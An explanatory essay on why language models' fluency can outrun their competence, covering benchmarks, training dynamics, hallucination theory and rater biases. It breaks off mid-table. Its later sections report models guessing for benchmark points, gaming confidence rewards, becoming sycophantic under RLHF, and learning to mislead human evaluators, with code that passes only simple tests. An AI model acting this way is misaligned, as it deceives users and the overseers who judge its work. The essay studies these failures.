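# Why language-model fluency and robust general competence can diverge

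## What fluency and general competence mean, and how each is measured

A language model is a computer program that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, called a token. A token is often a word, but it can also be part of a word or a punctuation mark. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way.

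*Fluency* is how grammatical, coherent and natural a text is, whether or not what it says is right. *General competence* is the ability to reach correct results across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Fluency and correctness can occur separately, as in a wrong diagnosis written in flawless prose or a correct proof written in broken English. Language models now write like capable people, so readers tend to assume they have a capable person's other abilities too. A related property, *robustness*, means keeping an ability when wording, format, numbers or setting change in ways that should not matter.

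### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather a large quantity of text, much of it from the web, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (the many numbers inside it) to make that token slightly more probable. As Borchmann (2025) notes in *Language Models Model Language*, this process minimises the expected surprisal of the next token. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that appeared. A token given a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token given one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The average surprisal over a text is the model's *loss* on that text.

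A model fresh from pretraining continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because some web pages contain lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further, which they call fine-tuning. They show it instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, they adjust it towards answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, prefer. The best-known form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also train it on tasks where a program can check the result, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. This last kind of training plays a large part in reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate tokens before they answer.

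### Scoring fluency

The obvious way to measure fluency is to have people rate how natural a text is, or choose the better of two texts. This is slow and expensive, and judges who mean to rate the prose may also react to the content.

Loss on fresh text is much easier to measure because it requires no judges, but it isn't a pure measure of fluency either. Predicting the word after "The capital of Australia is" takes factual knowledge as well as grammar, so a lower loss can come from improvement in either or both.

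Linguists isolate grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one small respect, of which only one is acceptable. The benchmark BLiMP has 67,000 such pairs, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" The tester adds up the log probabilities the model gives the words in each sentence and counts how often the acceptable sentence gets the higher total. Guessing would score 50%, and people score about 89%.

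A model that recognises good sentences may still write bad ones, so Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, also scored writing. They gave a model ten short openings, such as "Alice was" and "Once upon", and had it continue each one five times for roughly 200 tokens. A separate model, fine-tuned on more than 10,000 sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, then scored every sentence, and the average was the text's score. The method takes few resources and is repeatable, but because it scores each sentence separately, it cannot detect contradictions between sentences.

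### Scoring general competence and robustness

Researchers usually measure competence with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and use the scores to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so the score is only useful to the extent that the word problems represent it. The degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure is called *construct validity*, a concept psychologists developed for traits such as personality that they could not observe directly. Bean and colleagues give the example of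 AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because calculators are forbidden. A good score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. The team had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

Each benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities, so an estimate of general competence has to combine many, usually as an average or a statistical index. The combined score hides uneven performance. For example, a model that scores 90% in mathematics and 50% in law has the same average as one that scores 70% in both. An average over familiar tasks also doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar ones, which is part of the definition of general competence.

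Measuring robustness takes at least two runs, one on the original tasks and one on altered versions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines robustness by how performance changes under paraphrases, formatting changes, tool failures and mild shifts in conditions. It distinguishes this from consistency, which is whether repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures robustness to faults as accuracy when the tester introduces faults divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. A system whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The same calculation works for reworded questions. A system with 20% accuracy in both runs scores 1, so a robustness score means little without the accuracy figures.

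### Ratings from head-to-head results

Some abilities don't need a fixed set of questions, because the contestants can simply meet. Chess players have long had Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength in which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

When a player rated 1800 faces one rated 1600, the exponent is (1600 − 1800)/400 = −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76, which should amount to about 76 points over a hundred games. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 400-point rating lead gives about 0.91.

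After each game, the rating changes in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected result. If the multiplier is 20, the favourite in this example gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within the pool of players who produced them. The same arithmetic works for chess games and for votes on which of two chatbot answers people prefer. In the second case, the rating measures how well an answer wins votes.

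### Formal and functional competence

People have long judged minds by their conversation. *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023) traces this habit to Descartes, who attributed minds to other people because they use language creatively, and to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed conversation as a proxy for thought. The most influential attempt to distinguish language ability from thought in language models is *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* by Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), which *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in 2024.

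They distinguish two kinds of competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as that *blick* could be an English word but *bnick* could not, or that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. Functional competence is using language to get things done in the world, which draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and social understanding. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) adds that formal competence has to be learned again for each language, whereas a bilingual person can carry functional skills from one language to the other.

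Fluency is close to formal competence, but the two differ when it comes to coherence. Mahowald and colleagues give the example "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Both sentences are grammatical, but a reader would call the pair incoherent. Noticing the problem requires keeping track of which dogs exist, which Mahowald and colleagues count as functional competence. A long, coherent text is therefore already some evidence of more than grammatical ability.

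One argument for distinguishing fluency from general competence comes from studies of the human brain. A set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. Brain scans show that this language network does not respond in the same way when people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about what somebody else believes. Logic and mathematics engage a different set of areas, the multiple demand network, even when the problem is presented in words, and reasoning about other minds engages a third set. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, 43 people heard stories and watched silent films in a scanner, and activity in the areas for reasoning about minds tracked the characters' mental states with or without words.

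Mahowald and colleagues also cite people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, usually after a stroke. Some of them can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect. This evidence is more contested than the brain scans. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two such people. One could write the names of only 2 pictures out of 60, yet both did well at matching words to pictures. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* argues that such patients are the wrong ones for testing whether reasoning needs language, because people who have lost grammar but kept word meanings may still have inner speech to reason with. Patients with more severe loss, who fail even at matching single words to pictures, do show impaired reasoning. The scans are stronger evidence, though critics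 object to relying so heavily on brain imaging.

Mahowald and colleagues derive two fallacies from this distinction. The first is that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, and the second is that whatever is bad at thought must be bad at language. They are logically equivalent, since each is the contrapositive of the other, but different people fall for them. Enthusiasts infer from a model's fluent writing that it can think, while critics infer from its arithmetic errors that it hasn't learned English.

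In an April 2024 text that covers models up to GPT-4, they judged that formal competence in English was near human level and functional competence was patchy. A model trained on about as much text as a child hears had reached 86% on BLiMP. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three digits, and GPT-4 had the same trouble with larger numbers. In one of their examples, models had learned the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but could struggle to conclude, when told that the syntax was better, that the semantics was better too.

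A year after that verdict, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle wrote in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that intensive training after pretraining had markedly improved reasoning, though they still saw a clear gap. Mahowald and colleagues had thought that next-word prediction alone was probably not enough for functional competence, but they never claimed it was out of reach, and they expected progress from extra training and from separate modules.

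### Is the distinction a good one?

Functional competence is the weak point of the distinction because it groups together long division, knowing that pumpkins are orange, following a plot and getting a joke, which have little in common except that none is specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues themselves say that these abilities depend on different brain networks. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the distinction itself still needs justifying, and that even if adult brains handle language and thought separately, this doesn't show that the two developed separately. Language models give this objection some support. According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), they pick up pragmatic inference (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) while learning to produce language, although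 theorists had thought a learner needed it beforehand.

*Large Language Models* (2023) replies that the distinction is useful whether or not one accepts the neuroscience behind it. This seems right for testing models. We can test whether a good grammar score predicts a good arithmetic score without knowing whether brains handle the two separately. But the objection still matters in practice, because "This model lacks functional competence" is too vague to check. A useful claim has to name the ability. Mahowald and colleagues partly do this by treating the four areas one by one, and they complain that existing benchmarks mix them.

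Hanna and colleagues tested whether models keep formal and functional competence separate internally. In each of five models, they found the circuits for five formal and five functional tasks, where a circuit is the smallest part of the network that can do a task by itself. If models had something like the brain's language network, circuits for formal tasks should share many parts with one another and few with circuits for functional tasks. The formal circuits did share few parts with the functional ones, but they also shared few with one another. However, a circuit for one formal task could perform other formal tasks better than functional ones. These results support at most a partial separation, so the distinction is safer as a description of what models can do than of how they are built.

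Formal linguistic competence is less disputed. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, observe that people can now hold long, fluent, coherent conversations with the leading models, and they treat the models' mastery of normal usage as self-evident. Some linguists still deny that this amounts to knowing a language, but few users would notice the difference. Users have to decide whether to trust a model's next answer, and that depends partly on how much an improvement in fluency reveals about the model's other abilities.

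## How training teaches a model to sound right before it is right

During pretraining, a model can lower its loss by predicting the wording of a text better or by predicting its content better. The loss is a single number and doesn't record which of these happened. For a text of N tokens,

average loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The logarithm is the natural one, so the unit is the nat rather than the bit (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). Since this is a plain average of the tokens' surprisals, no token has extra weight for being important. In a doctor's letter, "the" counts as much as the dose.

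Suppose the training text is a 1,000-token answer to a medical question, and whether the answer is right depends on 20 of those tokens, such as the name of the drug and the dose. The model gives each of the 20 a probability of 0.25. If further training raises them all to 0.9, the loss on each falls by ln(0.9/0.25), or 1.281, and the average loss over the whole answer falls by 0.0256. If instead the 20 tokens stay at 0.25 and the other 980 each become 3% more probable, for example rising from 0.60 to 0.618, the loss on each of the 980 falls by only ln 1.03, or 0.0296, but the average loss falls by 0.0290, slightly more than in the first case.

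By this measure the smoother model has improved slightly more than the better-informed one, but it is no safer to ask about medicine. If the software samples each token from the model's probabilities, and we treat the samples as independent, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.25 gets all 20 right about once in a trillion attempts. At a probability of 0.9, it gets them all right 12% of the time. If the software always picks the most probable token instead, the model at 0.9 gets them all right every time.

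Training still rewards progress on the difficult tokens. Each decisive token reduced the loss 43 times as much as each ordinary one, and the ordinary tokens contributed more in total only because there were so many of them. Their contribution also runs out, since a token that already has a probability of 0.97 can reduce the loss by at most another 0.03. Once a model is fluent, most of the loss it can still remove is in tokens that are hard to predict. Some of these are hard only because the writer could have chosen any of several words, but others depend on knowledge or reasoning. We should therefore expect models to learn grammar and common phrasing early and the rest later.

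### What models learn first

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tested this by varying the amount of training text. It compared 12 models trained from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words with a standard model trained on about 30 billion. All were versions of RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words rather than by predicting the next one. For comparison, a child learning a language hears between 10 million and 100 million words.

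To find out what the models had learned, the team trained small classifiers to read features such as parts of speech from the models' internal activity. Training the models on about 10 million words was enough for 90% of the improvement on syntax. Scores on features related to meaning took longer to improve and were still rising slightly after 100 million words. The one commonsense task was a set of Winograd problems, which require working out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Scores on this task rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

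Results on the BLiMP sentence pairs were similar. Models trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and further text added only 6 points. Models learned subject-verb agreement almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words. Even the model trained on 30 billion words did poorly on quantifiers, where it had to prefer "Nobody ate more than two cookies" to "Nobody ate at least two cookies".

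The team also fine-tuned each model on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding that includes yes-or-no questions about a passage. Performance on most of these tasks improved fastest after 1 billion words of pretraining, and on nearly all of them it was still improving at 30 billion. A model could therefore have learned most of the grammar it would ever learn and still be bad at answering questions.

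The order in which models learn these skills is more certain than the amount of text each one requires. The commonsense result depends on a single task with noisy scores. Zhang and colleagues also cite a conflicting result by Raffel and colleagues, whose models did about as well on such tasks with 500 million words as with 34 billion. Raffel's team kept the total amount of training fixed, so the models with less text went over it many times. Performance on commonsense tasks may therefore depend more on long training than on new text. Developers now train on far more than 30 billion words, and no current assistant has grammar but little common sense. But the same delay can occur in learning anything that is rare in the training text, including most minor facts.

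### Copying a better model's style

Fine-tuning can also improve the style of a model's answers without improving their content. In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

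The team then ran tests with known answers: exam questions (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and factual questions about topics in Wikipedia (Natural Questions). On every test, the models trained on general conversations did no better than before, and sometimes worse. A second group of models, trained on 6,000 synthetic examples that resembled Natural Questions, did improve on that test.

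| Score on Natural Questions | Before imitation | After copying general conversations | After copying similar factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA model did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. That is almost the same as the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the model's answers before the training and 98% after. In one example, someone asks how one machine-learning method improves on another. The imitation model's answer is completely wrong, but it has an overview, a list and a closing summary, just like ChatGPT's.

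The loss formula suggests why this happened. Nearly every one of the thousands of training answers reinforces ChatGPT's layout and tone, while a particular fact may appear in only one. Gudibande and colleagues' own explanation is that the imitation data, roughly a thousandth the size of the pretraining data, was too small to add much knowledge. In their experiments, starting from a larger model helped much more than adding imitation data.

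Their study is good evidence that raters can miss a large difference in ability. It is weaker evidence about what small models can learn by copying, because its broad training data consisted of ordinary chats and its base models were GPT-2 (2019) and the first LLaMA models (early 2023). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that it had fine-tuned on worked solutions from its large reasoning model, R1. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) gives scores for two of them on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and the easier AMC. The model with 32 billion parameters solved 66.7% of the AIME problems and 95.0% of the AMC problems, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 23.3% and 65.0%. Some of this ability was already present in the Qwen models that DeepSeek started from, but a model can't solve 20 of 30 AIME problems just by copying a tone. The result also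 fits the last column of the table, where models improved at a task after training on good answers to the same kind of task. DeepSeek's solutions showed the intermediate steps, which gave the small models a method to copy as well as a style.

### When the right answer is improbable text

A model that has learned to produce probable text should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), using tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. One was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" You decode it by moving every letter back, which works equally well for sense and nonsense.

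The researchers took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then had a language model replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled the words of these altered sentences to get strings like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 13% when it was a shuffled string. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

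Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The left-hand term measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the right-hand term measures how probable that answer is as text in general. With a cipher, only one answer fits, so the left-hand term should be zero for every other candidate and the right-hand term should make no difference. But a neural network's estimate of the fit is imperfect, so wrong candidates keep a little probability. Suppose the correct decoding fits ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a thousand times more common as English. The wrong one then scores a hundred times higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it carried out this calculation.

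The errors this produces are often fluent. GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 12 places in the alphabet. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over a hundred times more common online because people use it to hide spoilers. So accuracy also depends on how familiar the task is. GPT-4 could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

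One objection is that letter puzzles are unfair to models because they process tokens rather than letters. The team checked this by having GPT-4 spell 1,000 single-token words, and it got 99.9% right. They used the simplest prompts and argued only that improbable answers are harder for language models to produce, not impossible.

A year later, the same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model did much better overall, especially on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% against 100%). On shift ciphers, though, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more intermediate tokens when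 the answer was improbable, so token use showed some of the extra difficulty even where accuracy held up.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (early 2025) reports similar results from other reasoning models, which were given ciphers whose answers were nonsense words. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, got none right at any of three shifts. DeepSeek's R1 decoded its example, but only after a long chain of reasoning in which it repeatedly treated the correct answer as doubtful because it "does not make sense in English". A preference for plausible text usually helps, since most messages make sense, but it causes trouble when the correct answer is odd.

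### Why false statements come out fluent

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a statistical explanation of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

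Their explanation of why pretraining causes these errors begins with an easier problem. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors, and the task is to label each one. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Spelling mistakes are easy to catch in this way because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow none, so for a person whose birthday was not in the training text, the model can do no better than guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly at labelling must also do badly at generating:

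error rate ≥ 2 × (mislabelling rate) − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

For an unknown birthday, the mislabelling rate is close to one half, so the first term is close to 1. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and how often such statements really occur. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. The lower limit on the error rate is therefore close to 1, so nearly every such birthday the model generates will be wrong.

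The training text also gives an estimate of how common such gaps are. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's wrong, because his appears many times.

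A language model can write fluently and still get facts wrong. Every sentence it trains on illustrates patterns of grammar, but an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in only one obituary. The model can therefore learn to write a grammatical sentence about that birthday long before it can give the correct date.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, although Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real text to make more errors. It also doesn't establish whether a statement is true in the ordinary sense if the theory has no independent notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theory of Kalai and Vempala, on which the proof builds, had no such notion and counted anything that the source of the documents could contain as a fact. Finally, the result applies only to calibrated models. An uncalibrated model that looks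 up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates.

### Why models guess

Developers could train a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so even an unlikely guess raises the model's expected score.

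Two models might each be able to answer 70 out of 100 questions. If the first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 30, it scores 70. If the second guesses and gets a fifth of those right, it scores 76 and ranks higher, even though it has also made 24 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

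The remedy they propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the rule in the question. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × penalty

which is above zero only when p is greater than penalty/(1 + penalty). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). That gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the example drops from 76 points to 52, while the cautious model keeps its 70.

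This argument about incentives doesn't on its own show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from scoring. Training experiments provide more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models with some reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) compares several such schemes, including TruthRL, which uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. Its own method trains models toward a confidence target the developer chooses, and largely preserved their general abilities.

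Some developers train models to state their confidence in each answer and reward them when that confidence matches the result. A model can score well by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models did this under some reward formulas, mostly by declining to answer, which the scoring counted as wrong. Other formulas largely removed the problem.

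### The case that better prediction brings competence

Many researchers think it is misleading to contrast predicting text with understanding its subject, because a sufficiently good predictor has to model whatever the text is about. No collection of text contains every multiplication, so a model that has to complete ones it has never seen, such as "37 × 48 =", will do best if it learns to multiply. Similarly, predicting the last step of a proof is easier for a system that can follow the proof, and predicting what a character will do is easier for one that keeps track of what the character wants.

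A language model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities exactly match those of real text. Kalai and colleagues note that such a model would make no errors if the text contained none, though training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. The objective therefore doesn't favour fluency over correctness in the long run. But training stops well before the model reaches an exact match, and real text contains mistakes that a perfect predictor would reproduce.

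Much of the evidence above is also compatible with this view. Zhang and colleagues found that models learned commonsense late, but did learn it. McCoy and colleagues found that improbable answers were harder for models, but that a better model got more of them right. Borchmann goes further and argues that a model doesn't need contact with the world beyond text. To use a word like "justice" correctly, he argues, it only needs to have mastered the word's relations to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. That is a reasonable standard for knowing a language, but it is less helpful for judging whether a particular answer is right, since the wrong dose of a drug fits into a sentence just as well as the right one.

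Developers also no longer train models on prediction alone. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. A correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. The training program raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts and lowers it for those in the worse ones. In one common method, GRPO, it compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below.

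This removes the problem in the medical example at the start of this section. All 1,000 tokens of an attempt now share one score, which depends only on whether the answer is right. Making the other 980 tokens smoother doesn't raise the score unless it helps the model reach the right answer. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this move from minimising prediction error to maximising reward may be one of the main reasons for o1's improvement.

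Training models to reason has produced large gains. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, cites near-perfect scores for o1 on the Dutch Mathematics B exam. The difference also shows in simpler tasks, such as counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), not as individual letters. R1, which the same company trained to reason, spells the word out and counts correctly.

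By 2026, a fluent solution to a standard exercise was usually also correct. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that language models averaged 96% on ordinary problems in discrete probability. On counterintuitive problems, many of which needed no harder mathematics, they averaged only 59%. Models that reasoned explicitly generally did better than those that answered directly, and an average across models is a poor guide to the best of them. But the pattern resembles the one in *Embers of Autoregression*, where models made more errors when the correct answer was not the one that usually follows similar text.

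A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Under the simple reward described above, an attempt that reaches the right number through a mistake gets the same reward as a valid solution. Reasoning models sometimes stop and announce a new approach. These announcements are poor evidence of insight, though readers may take them for it. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that R1 actually changed its plan in only about 5% of its solutions to a set of mathematics problems, and that those solutions were typically less accurate than the rest. The lower accuracy may be because models change course mostly on problems that are already going badly.

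Right-or-wrong rewards also bring back the incentive to guess, because answering "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a mistake. A developer who wants honest uncertainty as well as correct answers has to design the reward to encourage both.

The larger limit is the need for a way to check answers. Improvement has been greatest in mathematics with known answers and code with good tests, which are easy to check. Even in mathematics, some benchmarks use a language model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. No program can reliably tell whether a legal opinion is sound, a history essay weighs its evidence fairly, or a business plan will work. Training on mathematics and code may help with these tasks indirectly, but for direct feedback developers rely largely on preference training, in which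 the reward depends on what a reader thinks of the answer.

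## How human ratings reward the manner of an answer

Preference training begins with people comparing answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, then picks the better one. Training takes far more feedback than people can supply, so developers use the raters' choices to build a substitute for the raters, called a *reward model*. This second model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single number, its reward. In the usual formula, if answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B,

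P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers adjust the reward model until this formula gives high probabilities to the choices the raters made. The formula is the Elo formula on a different scale. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to an Elo lead of 174 points, or a predicted 73% chance that raters choose the higher-scoring answer.

The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Nothing in this process checks the answers against the facts, so correctness raises the reward only to the extent that it influenced the raters.

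### How a small bias grows

Suppose the raters know little about the subject. They choose a correct answer over an incorrect one in the same tone 60% of the time, and a confident answer over a hesitant one with the same content 70% of the time. The fitted reward is then ln(60/40), or 0.41, for being correct and ln(70/30), or 0.85, for sounding confident. If these rewards add, a confident wrong answer scores 0.44 higher than a hesitant correct one, and the formula predicts that raters will prefer it 61% of the time.

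Training can also amplify raters' mild preferences. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original model. In theory, the optimal model under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If raters choose an answer with bullet points over one without them 55% of the time, bullet points add 0.20 to the reward. With β at 0.1, a model that used bullet points in half its answers would end up using them in 88%.

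Human ratings can also reward *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with a user's premises or preferences despite contrary evidence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence for this as mostly observational, and proposes that biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then makes the model more sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, credits Shapira and Benade with showing that whether sycophancy increases or decreases depends on the bias in the comparisons. If raters mark down flattery, the same training should reduce sycophancy.

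### What raters notice

Human raters give correctness less weight than one would hope. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors and misstatements of the prompt's contents lowered it much less.

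Factual errors are harder to find than refusals, so raters agree less about them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. First impressions also seem to affect their judgments. When the researchers displayed an answer under the wrong prompt, which made it irrelevant but no less true, raters reported more factual errors in it.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They collected ratings of 1,500 outputs and checked a sample of 300 themselves for each type of error. The crowd workers tended to miss factual errors, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more errors than usual in cautious answers, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

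Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This doesn't establish that assertiveness caused the high scores, since good answers may also sound more assured. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, so raters who trusted technical vocabulary would sometimes have been right. The researchers' own checks are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing for. The models in the study are long obsolete, but its main finding is about the raters, and it would help explain why the crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' study rated imitation models so highly.

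### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

If raters trust answers written in a certain manner, a model trained on their choices might learn to write that way even when its answer is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program.

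For the story questions, the researchers tried one reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and another that learned from general votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten.

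The share of outputs that people accepted as correct rose in all three cases, but the share that was actually correct barely changed. The table's last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
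| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

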